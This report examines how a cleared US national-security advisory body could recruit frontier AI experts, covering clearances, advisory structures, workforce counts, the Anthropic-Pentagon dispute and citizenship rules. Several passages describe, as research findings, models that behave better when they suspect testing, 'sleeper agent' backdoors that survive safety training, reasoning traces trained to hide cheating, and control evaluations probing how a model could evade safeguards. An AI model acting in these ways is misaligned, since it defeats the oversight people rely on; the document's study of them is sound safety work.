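# Staffing a cleared national-security advisory body with frontier AI expertise

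## What a cleared advisory body does and whom it must recruit

A cleared advisory body is a panel of outside experts who hold security clearances and give a government agency technical advice on matters it cannot discuss in public. Members usually have other jobs, often at universities or companies, and serve for a few days or weeks a year. They answer questions from an agency, which sponsors the study and may ignore the answer.

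In the United States the practice dates from the early Cold War. JASON, a group of about 70 scholars that physicists founded in 1960, does classified and unclassified studies for several agencies. The Pentagon also appoints a board of its own, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board (STIB). It formed this board in 2026 out of the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board, a merger announced in the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

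Neither group developed around artificial intelligence. A panel on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, would need people who have built such models, tested them, or worked on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend and checking that they do. Most of these people work for a few private companies, known as frontier labs, and many come from abroad.

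### Why an agency asks outsiders

Scientists mostly rely on other scientists to catch their mistakes, and secrecy makes that harder. The science writer Finkbeiner (2011), who has also written a history of JASON, reports its members' view in *JASON past, present, and future* that classified science, which nobody can send out for peer review, goes on in small, isolated communities and risks losing touch with reality. An outside panel with clearances substitutes for the missing reviewers.

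The other reason is candour, which JASON's sponsors illustrated for Finkbeiner with a hypothetical case. An agency director wants a technology that turns out not to work. The agency's own science board hesitates to kill it and recommends further research. The director suspects the board is being polite and asks JASON. In a real case, JASON studied an army project for a rail gun, which drives projectiles along metal rails with electric current. It found that such a gun could outshoot conventional artillery but that fitting it on a tank would require too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon ended the programme.

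It is hard to know how often this works. JASON did not formally track what became of its studies, and half to three-quarters of them were classified when Finkbeiner wrote, so the members' belief that they had saved the government billions of dollars is a guess. There is firmer evidence for the nuclear work. A 1995 JASON study found that scientists could vouch for the weapons stockpile without test explosions, which allowed the Clinton administration to sign the test ban treaty. Congress has at times withheld renewed funding from a stockpile programme until JASON reviewed it.

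### When a question about AI needs a clearance

Many questions about AI do not require a cleared panel. Labs publish test results, anyone can pay to use most leading models, and much alignment research is public. An agency that wonders whether language models invent citations can ask any competent researcher. There is a case for a cleared panel when the answer depends on how the agency has deployed the model: the data it has connected, the tools and permissions it has granted, and the people who act on the output.

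US agencies were already using commercial AI models on classified systems when the Department of War made its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, under which eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, will supply AI for two types of military network. Impact Level 6 handles information up to Secret and Impact Level 7 handles more restricted material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to other vendors' models after a dispute over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Decoder reported that a joint task force of Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA) was set to assess how to deploy commercial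 models safely on the most highly classified networks.

Some of the testing is secret as well. An executive order of June 2026 directs the NSA and other agencies to build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. Companies choose whether to hand over models before release, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that they cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was helping to carry out the order by September. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) pointed out in a letter about the order that the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers. The letter also cited reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian tester of frontier models, had been told to stop publishing its findings. A scientist would need a clearance to read the benchmark and check whether it measures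 the right thing.

Contracts can be secret too. In May 2026 officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a classified contract would let the NSA keep using Anthropic's products, with a provision meant to prevent the model from being used on Americans' data. Determining whether that provision works is partly an engineering problem that requires access to the system.

Public statements are a poor guide even to unclassified systems. The Department of War announced in the spring that personnel using GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own). In September an official with access to the same platform complained to Vincent that they could not build agents on it. Both accounts could be true of different users or different kinds of agent, but an outsider cannot tell.

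Alignment is another reason for testers to hold clearances. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an agent trained to reach a coin in an obstacle course. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the right edge. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, and no test on the original courses could have exposed the difference. Faults like this appear when a system is used in conditions that differ from those it was tested in. In military and intelligence work, the conditions of use are often secret, so a tester without a clearance has to guess at them.

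An unconvincing mock-up of an intelligence system can also mislead testers, because a model that suspects a test might behave better than it would in the real system. CNAS reports that on some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic inhibited the parts of the model associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more. CNAS recommends testing in realistic replicas of national-security systems, and someone who knows the real systems has to judge whether the replicas are accurate.

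Agencies can already consult cleared AI experts, but those experts work for the vendors. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promised cleared engineers to help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". These people probably know OpenAI's models better than any professor does, but an agency that asks them whether a model is fit for a task is asking the company to evaluate its own product. CNAS wants the government to be able to evaluate models without relying solely on developers' claims. An advisory body therefore needs people who have a lab researcher's knowledge but don't share a lab's interest in the result.

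### Clearances, compartments and secure rooms

A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. The levels are based on the harm that disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To see classified information, a clearance holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know that particular information for their work.

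Some classified information carries restrictions beyond its classification level. Intelligence agencies keep much of their material, especially anything that could reveal a source or a collection method, in compartments open only to named people. This material is called Sensitive Compartmented Information, and "TS/SCI" means Top Secret eligibility plus access to it. A special access program, such as one for a new weapon, has tighter access rules than its classification level alone would require. TS/SCI does not by itself entitle someone to access such a program or even to know its name.

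People read and discuss compartmented material in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building accredited as secure against intrusion and eavesdropping. They leave their phones outside and keep any classified notes in the facility. Running a SCIF takes staff and money. In May 2026, the Pentagon wanted a contractor to support JASON by maintaining a SCIF, controlling classified documents and managing clearances up to TS/SCI and special access levels, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026).

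Advisers must travel and keep fixed hours. According to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), the board was to meet in Huntsville, Alabama, for three days in May, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., to consider whether a missile test site and an army garrison on Kwajalein Atoll should join the Pentagon's official list of major test ranges. The department closed all three days to the public because the classified material was too intertwined with the unclassified to discuss separately. An AI researcher on such a panel would face the same routine and would also be unable to run classified experiments on their own computers.

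### Four legal forms for an adviser

The same expert can advise the same agency under legal arrangements that differ in who chooses the adviser, who pays and which ethics rules apply.

The Pentagon pays MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, to manage JASON, whose members are not federal appointees. Agencies order studies through MITRE's contract. A one-year order from March 2026 was worth up to $7.0 million, according to the contract database HigherGov. The arrangement lasts only as long as an agency will fund it, and in 2019 the Pentagon moved to cancel the contract (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

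The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board (STIB) is a federal advisory committee, a panel with outside members that an agency sets up or uses under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Under its *Charter* (2026), the Pentagon appoints up to 40 members, and those from outside government serve as special government employees. These are temporary federal appointees who are expected to work at most 130 days a year and face lighter ethics rules than regular staff. They receive travel costs but no pay, work on tasks assigned in writing by the Pentagon's leadership, and may not advise on individual procurements.

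An agency can bring in an individual consultant under section 3109 of title 5 of the US Code, which covers temporary or intermittent experts and consultants. STIB's outside members serve under the same statute. The agency may pay the consultant, and the Advisory Committee Act's rules on balanced membership and public notice do not apply because one person is not a committee.

A reserve officer serves in the armed forces part-time. The services can commission specialists directly from civilian life, without the usual years in the junior ranks. The officer then advises from inside the chain of command, under military law, and so has closer access but somewhat less independence.

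### The expertise wanted

A distinguished computer scientist may know little of what a cleared advisory body needs. Four kinds of knowledge matter most, and few people have all of them.

The first is experience of training and evaluating frontier models. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this text for signs of cheating. If an agency refuses to buy any model whose reasoning shows such signs, developers have an incentive to train the signs away. CNAS warns that this training may hide the cheating instead of stopping it. The agency's seemingly sensible rule would then make the models harder to check. Someone who has trained such models is likely to foresee this problem.

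Alignment research is a separate skill. Labs have mostly tried to make their models helpful, honest and harmless, while military and intelligence work requires a model to withhold information from people without the right clearance, support deception of an adversary and sometimes assist in the use of force. The difficulty is getting a model to do these things only when someone has authorised them.

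Another relevant field is interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally. It is valuable because observing a model's outputs can miss hidden behaviour. Anthropic's researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to behave normally until they encountered a particular trigger. These models passed standard safety evaluations, so an agency relying only on those evaluations would have accepted them. The hidden behaviour also survived further safety training.

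AI security covers theft of a model, tampering with its training data, and hostile inputs that turn it against its user. It also covers what CNAS calls control evaluations, in which testers assume the model itself is working against its operators. In these evaluations, a red team gets the access the model would have, such as to email or code repositories, and looks for ways to do harm without triggering the safeguards.

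Congress added to the demand in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards for publicly available models in classified environments, according to ETO AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. Such standards date quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that the industry's leaders change every month, perhaps every week.

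### Five tests and four invented candidates

A candidate for a cleared AI panel has to pass five tests.

1. Current expertise: the candidate knows how today's frontier models are made and how they fail, including what the labs have not published.
2. Citizenship: full clearances go to US citizens. A foreign-born person may be one; a foreign national is not, and can at most receive a limited access authorization, which covers specified information no higher than Secret for one project.
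3. Clearance: investigators look into the candidate's life, and officials then weigh the results and grant or deny eligibility, a stage known as adjudication.
4. Conflicts: the candidate's job, shares and other interests must leave room for advice on AI. The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Membership Balance Plan* (2026) requires members to deliberate free from conflicts of interest.
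5. Selection: whoever controls the seats, a cabinet secretary for STIB or the group's own leaders for JASON, has to want this person.

A job at a frontier lab is the surest way to pass the first test, but it will likely make the fourth harder to pass.

Four candidates, all invented, show how differently the tests can fall on people who might each look like an obvious choice.

Candidate A, a naturalised US citizen who came from China, does alignment research at a frontier lab and holds equity in it.

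Candidate B, a US-born professor of computer science, has tenure and no ties to any lab.

Candidate C is a Canadian citizen who left a frontier lab to work for a nonprofit.

Candidate D is a US-born researcher who recently left a frontier lab and still owns vested shares in the company.

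## Where frontier AI and alignment experts work, and who would serve

An agency applying the first test, current expertise, would recruit from a small field. Between several hundred and a few thousand people worldwide work on technical AI safety, depending on who is counted. Far fewer know how the labs trained their newest models.

### Counting the field

The most detailed public head count of people working on AI safety dates from September 2025. Its compiler searched for organisations that work on AI safety, looked at their websites and estimated each one's full-time staff. The total was about 620 technical researchers at active organisations, up from an estimate of 300 in 2022, plus about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical entries break down by employer roughly as follows.

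| Employer | Technical staff, September 2025 | What distorts the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 (Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5) | Omits xAI, and staff who do safety work only part of the time |
| Universities | 130, in 16 groups | Omits academics who don't call their work AI safety |
| Government bodies | 50, nearly all at the UK's AI Security Institute | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation appears only in the policy count, with 10 people |
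| Nonprofits, small companies and independents | 350 | Includes training programmes, and lists one nonprofit twice |

These numbers are rough. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, while the list gives 10, and another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference that repeats the totals, adds that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours counts "several thousand people" because it includes more researchers at labs and universities.

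The lab figure is the least reliable. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March 2026, makes a rough estimate of the number of people working on AI safety. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counts about 373 people working full-time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the 373 work at OpenAI, where the September list has 15. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 185 safety researchers in six months, so the two counts must cover different jobs, and Mentat points out that the column's figure has no clear definition. Such a rough estimate doesn't show how many of those 200 do alignment research rather than, for instance, filter harmful requests.

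Even so, labs employ only about one in seven of the listed researchers, or two in five if Olson's figure replaces the list's. Experience training frontier models is almost exclusive to the labs, and most of the people who have it are among the 11,000 employees, not the 373. A panel that wants both kinds of expertise can recruit alignment researchers from many places but will find model builders in very few.

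The field has been growing by about 21% a year, which would put the September total near 780 by now. Most of the newcomers are junior. AI safety fellowship programmes expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, several times the number of listed technical jobs, while organisations complain that they can't find enough experienced researchers to supervise them. An advisory panel needs those experienced researchers, and some specialities may have hardly any. According to one public catalogue, only an estimated 5 to 20 full-time researchers work on defending models against poisoned training data.

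### What lab staff know that outsiders do not

Staff at a frontier lab can work with models that nobody outside the lab has used. They may also know what data and rewards the lab used to train a model, which attempts failed, and the model's unpublished test results.

A joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each posted on 5 December 2026 gives an idea of how much this can matter. The companies disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the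 public and don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

An outsider can do little with the government's public statements about the encryption flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA issued a notice calling the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, and neither could a professor of cryptography, because nobody has named an affected algorithm.

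An agency head might reasonably ask a cleared panel how long it will take a foreign lab's models to find the same weaknesses. The answer depends on how capable the models that already found them were, how much computing they used and how much the researchers had to guide them, and the two companies are withholding those details.

Anthropic had been far more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme for digital signatures, and the other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside cryptographer's commentary, explains that the HAWK attack is easy to check because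 Anthropic can hand over the code, and anyone can run it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check because, even with a machine-checked proof, a human expert has to confirm that the right theorem was proved.

So the lab published details only when the results were harmless. That is sensible, but it leaves the public record thinnest on the capabilities an agency would worry about most. Labs limit public access to some products too. When OpenAI announced the broad release of its Astra model in September, it said the model had crossed a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and at first limited its strongest abilities in that area to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The version available to the public was therefore weaker at first.

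A lab employee's inside knowledge is mostly about one lab, so a panel whose only lab employee came from OpenAI would still have to guess about Google. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misalignment in the summer of 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) notes that the models were publicly available.

### Whether outsiders know enough, and how fast knowledge ages

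There is a reasonable case that a panel could do without lab staff. Labs publish a lot of their research, including Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiments, which gave researchers reason to distrust a model's good behaviour under test. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine its internals, which customers of a closed model can't do. Partly for that reason, interpretability research thrives outside the labs. The September list has 29 people at the start-up Goodfire and 12 in David Bau's university group. Government evaluators also see some models before release.

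Experts outside the labs seem as able as lab employees to advise on how models fail in general. A professor who has read the sleeper-agent work and repeated it on an open-weight model can warn an agency against relying on behavioural tests as well as an Anthropic employee can. Outsiders are less well placed to advise on a particular vendor's model on a classified network, because an open-weight model with different training may not have the same faults. They also can't learn much from evaluators who have access to vendors' models, since the main US civilian tester has reportedly been ordered to stop publishing.

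But part of the gap is a lack of access, which an agency could fix without recruiting from a lab. The government learned of the cryptographic weaknesses because the companies reported them. A cleared academic cryptographer could read the same report and probably judge the mathematics better than most AI researchers. The academic may not know what to ask for, though. Someone who has trained frontier models would know to ask whether the developer had penalised signs of cheating in the model's written reasoning. A panel may therefore need only a few members with lab experience, along with academics and a right to see the vendors' documents.

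Former lab staff could supply that experience for a while. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly their knowledge ages, but particular facts can become outdated within months. A researcher who left Anthropic in July, when the attacks it had published affected no system in use, might well have missed the findings behind the December statement. The companies haven't given dates, so this is uncertain. CNAS's figures also show that test awareness rose sharply from one Claude model to its successor, so an adviser who knew only the older model would have trusted the newer one's test results too much.

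Knowledge of how training and testing tend to go wrong probably lasts longer, particularly if the person stays close to the labs. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates new models. She is still among the best-informed people in the field, largely because METR works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Of the invented candidates, C, who left a lab for a nonprofit, could keep up the same way if the nonprofit has similar access. D has only just left and may be more useful to an agency today than C, but will lose some of that advantage during a long wait for a clearance.

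### The independent supply and the competition for it

Few people fit the profile of Candidate B, the tenured professor with no lab ties. Of the 16 university groups on the September list, one is at Cambridge and one is at Peking University, and the other 14 have a little over 100 people in total. One of the 14 is a student team at Harvard, and many members of the others are presumably doctoral students, so there may be no more than a few dozen senior academics. The count would be higher if it included researchers who work on topics such as the robustness of language models but don't call it safety, and some of them would suit a panel well.

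The government institutes are another source of people without a commercial stake. The UK's AI Security Institute had about 50 technical and 25 governance staff on the September list, making it larger than any lab's safety team by the same count. Its American counterpart has 10 people and could spare few of them.

Departures from the labs have enlarged the pool of independent experts in 2026, though nobody has published a count. Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September that he had resigned from Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days that followed. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. That month Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, publicly urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. If many took his advice,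 agencies would have more independent experts to choose from, and those experts would be well informed for a year or so. After that, hardly any safety-minded experts might have inside knowledge of recent models.

There may be more people to persuade. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than humans can control it. The Chinese financial site 金融界 mentions the letter in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (roughly, "Even $500,000 a year can't fill the jobs"; 2026), its account of a Business Insider report on METR.

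METR's hiring difficulties suggest that an agency would also struggle to recruit. METR had 35 staff in August, only four more than it listed the previous September, and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. STIB, by comparison, offers its outside members their travel costs. Barnes told Business Insider that she would like METR's team to be many times larger and could raise the money, but that there weren't enough people to hire. Government bodies, companies and religious groups had come to METR for help in understanding and testing AI.

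New auditing work is also increasing demand for these experts. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six AI companies are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Auditing a frontier lab takes much the same skills as serving on a cleared AI panel. It is likely to pay better, and access to the lab's current models would help auditors keep their knowledge up to date. But an auditor who also serves on the panel could have a client whose products the panel has to judge.

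Government bodies also compete with each other for these experts. At its first meeting in October, the administration's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risk that covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The force also asked Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents, and both projects will need staff. Many officials seem to want the help. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, describes a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the risk of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department.

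### What AI professionals think of defence work

An expert who could serve may not want to, and the surveys on this are out of date. *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares two of them, CSET's 2019 survey of AI professionals at US companies and a 2021 survey of software engineers by the research organisation RAND.

In the 2019 survey, 38% of respondents felt positive about working on Defense Department projects and 40% were neutral. Elsewhere CSET reports that only 7% felt extremely negative. The 2021 respondents were mostly comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, and overwhelmingly comfortable with protective uses and uses away from the battlefield. But 71% were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised. Machine-learning researchers expressed similar views in another survey from the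 period, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons, objected less to military logistics, and had relatively little trust in the armed forces of the countries where they worked.

In a 2019 survey reported by CSET, 59% of respondents chose the harm it might cause as the most convincing reason to refuse defence-funded work. The second most common choice was a lack of say over matters such as publication and the project's aims. That concern applies fairly strongly to cleared panels, since members can't publish their classified findings and the sponsor sets the question. However, about 40% said that stronger commitments to safety and privacy, or a defensive purpose, would make them more willing. People who knew the Department of Defense better, or whose employers had worked for it, tended to be more positive. Checking whether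 a model is safe to deploy looks a lot like the protective work that respondents favoured.

These survey results deserve little weight today. The 2019 survey drew 164 responses (a 1.4% response rate) and the 2021 survey drew 1,178 (1.1%), so respondents may be quite unlike those who didn't answer. Both surveys predate the labs' classified contracts, and neither included a question about advising, which an engineer might accept while refusing to build a weapon. There doesn't appear to have been a comparable survey of frontier-lab staff since, so the best evidence is their conduct in 2026, most of which relates to one dispute.

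### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on highly restricted classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon. It had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), whose account follows the court's opinion, describes what followed. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department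 ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Courts have since ruled both ways. A federal judge in San Francisco sided with Anthropic over the summer and called the Pentagon's conduct retaliatory. In September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a parallel case. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national-security officials backed the request, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). In late November, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed several earlier rulings that had favoured the executive.

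The determination is about Claude and does not bar Anthropic's researchers from advising the government. But the Pentagon appoints STIB's members, and Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials publicly attacked Amodei's character during the standoff. An official who nominated an Anthropic alignment researcher for the board would risk getting into trouble. Excluding Anthropic's researchers would be a considerable loss if the September list is roughly right, because 40 of the 90 frontier-lab safety researchers on it worked at Anthropic.

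Other parts of the government have continued to work with Anthropic. The NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, negotiated a classified contract to keep using Anthropic's products, and officials consulted the company closely before the December statement on cryptography. Anthropic said during the standoff, in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, that it remained ready to support national security. An intelligence agency that needed an Anthropic researcher's advice could probably get it. JASON would also have more freedom than STIB because it chooses its own members, although it depends on agencies for funding.

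The dispute may also affect what advisers from other companies are willing to say. The 17 former officials argue that the Pentagon punished Anthropic partly for its leaders' public comments and policy positions. The appeals court's majority instead saw a genuine security risk. But even a suspicion that the former officials are right could make a researcher at another lab hesitate to tell the Pentagon that a system it favours is unsafe, and getting such candid advice is much of the reason for having an outside panel.

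The dispute set off protests well beyond Anthropic, which bears on who would accept an invitation. During the February standoff, more than 100 Google workers wrote to Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, and employees of rival labs signed letters supporting Anthropic's position. In April, Google still agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified settings for all lawful purposes and to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). OpenAI's agreement is reportedly stricter, and the company says it keeps full discretion over its safety mechanisms. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who had campaigned for months against Google making such a deal, resigned and described the campaign in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

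Some of the protesters would surely turn down a seat on a cleared panel. In a letter quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*, Google staff asked the company to reject all classified work. Some 20 directors and vice-presidents signed it openly. Others objected to the terms rather than to working for the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon agreement because she thought the company had announced it before defining the safeguards. In her resignation post, quoted in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI's hardware research leader quits after Pentagon deal*, she wrote that AI has an important role in national security.

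People who share Kalinowski's views might be easier to recruit than their resignations suggest. A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that colleagues feared the military would use their systems in dangerous ways that they could neither see nor verify. Seats on a cleared panel would let a few of them see how the military uses the systems. But they could not tell their colleagues what they found, and they could do little more than advise against anything alarming. Turner complained that Google could not veto how the Pentagon used its models, and an adviser couldn't either.

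## The citizenship rule and the foreign-born workforce

Only US citizens can get security clearances, so an expert who knows the current models and is willing to advise may still be ineligible. Many of the people who build and study frontier models in the United States are not citizens. Nobody has published how many, but between three and six in ten of the leading researchers seems a fair guess.

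### The rule and its exception

The rule comes from *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995). To be eligible for classified information, a person must be a US citizen, undergo a background investigation, and have a history that indicates loyalty to the United States and freedom from "conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. The order covers experts, consultants, members of the armed forces and contractors' staff, so hiring an adviser under a different arrangement doesn't avoid the rule. A JASON member who works through MITRE's contract and a STIB member with a federal appointment must both be citizens.

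An agency with compelling reasons may make an exception to the citizenship rule and give a foreign national with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific project. The information must be something the United States could release to that person's country, and investigators must be able to cover the last ten years of the person's life. Only the agency head or a designated senior official can relax these conditions.

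For contractors' staff, the exception takes the form of a limited access authorization (LAA). Section 117.10(k) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for companies that do classified work, sets the conditions. The person must have unique or unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs, a senior official at the contracting agency must approve, and no "cleared or clearable" US citizen can be readily available. The word "clearable" makes the last condition demanding, because a citizen who has never held a clearance but could get one counts against the application.

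DCSA's *Limited Access Authorizations (LAA) for Non-U.S. Citizens* sets out the procedure. (DCSA is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles clearances for contractors.)

1. The contractor gets a written decision from a disclosure official that the person may see the information, or an export licence that the State Department has approved.
2. The official responsible for the contract endorses the request form.
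3. The contractor sends DCSA the form, the disclosure decision or licence, proof of the person's foreign citizenship, and a certificate of any foreign clearance. Before DCSA grants access it also needs a technology control plan, which is a written procedure for keeping the person away from everything else.
4. If DCSA approves the application, the person fills in the standard clearance questionnaire and goes through the same type of investigation as a candidate for Top Secret.

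Even then, access goes no higher than Secret and ends when the project does. DCSA treats any access outside the project's scope as a compromise of classified information.

The justification would probably be the hardest part to write. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), which covers the nuclear laboratories, requires a contractor to describe in detail the steps it took to find a US citizen. An agency could hardly claim that no citizen can advise on alignment, but it might credibly say so of a speciality with hardly any full-time researchers, such as defending models against poisoned training data.

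### Why an LAA cannot support a seat on a panel

A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) excludes most of what a cleared AI panel would want to discuss. The holder can't see Top Secret information or intelligence information at any level. The holder also can't see information about communications security, which would presumably rule out much of the government's work on the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December. Access to another government's classified information requires that government's consent.

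The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008) sets a separate citizenship requirement for access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The head of an intelligence agency can make exceptions to the directive's other standards, but only the Director of National Intelligence or the director's designee can make one to the citizenship requirement. That exception requires a letter showing a compelling need. A foreign AI researcher could therefore get SCI access in principle. There seems to be no public count of such exceptions, and a director seems unlikely to sign one for a part-time adviser when citizens with similar skills are available.

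Information about the design of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, and a Top Secret clearance doesn't cover it. The Department of Energy requires a further authorization, called Q or L depending on sensitivity. An LAA under the contractor rules isn't valid for Restricted Data either. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement to this rule*, the United States may share Restricted Data with another country only under a formal agreement for cooperation. This would keep a foreign national out of JASON's work on the nuclear stockpile.

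Even if an agency obtained an LAA for a foreign researcher, the researcher might be able to work on a project but would still need a clearance to be a member of JASON or STIB. JASON's members work on different studies for different sponsors, at levels up to TS/SCI. A researcher with an LAA for one Secret-level study would need a new disclosure decision and a new justification for each additional study, and could not talk to colleagues about the rest. Joining STIB would be harder still, because a member with access to only one topic could not have stayed in the room for the board's closed meeting in Huntsville.

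### What the workforce figures count

Most figures about foreign AI talent measure where people were born or studied. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites estimates from CSET and from MacroPolo, whose Global AI Talent Tracker follows where leading researchers studied and where they work. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) gives a similar estimate for elite researchers. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) and the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) give broader figures.

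| Figure | What it counts | Why it isn't the non-citizen share |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% (CSET, July 2023) | Leading US-based AI researchers who were foreign-born or foreign-educated | Includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad |
| 38%, up from 29% five years earlier (MacroPolo) | Authors at leading AI conferences who took their first degree in China | Not limited to people working in the United States |
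| About 72% (Kraus) | Elite AI researchers who took their first degree outside the United States | Not limited to people working there, and misses foreigners who came as undergraduates |
| 66% (Institute for Progress) | Start-ups with an immigrant founder, among 50 promising US AI companies in 2019 | One immigrant among several founders is enough |
| More than half (Institute for Progress) | Foreign nationals among people who earned US doctorates in science and engineering fields, 2015 to 2017 | Records citizenship at graduation; many have since naturalised or left |
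| About 58% (National Academies) | Computer and mathematical scientists with PhDs who were born abroad | Includes naturalised citizens and covers far more than AI |

Only the doctorate figure measures citizenship, and it is about ten years old. The labs could settle the matter from their personnel records, but Just Security notes that company-level figures are not public.

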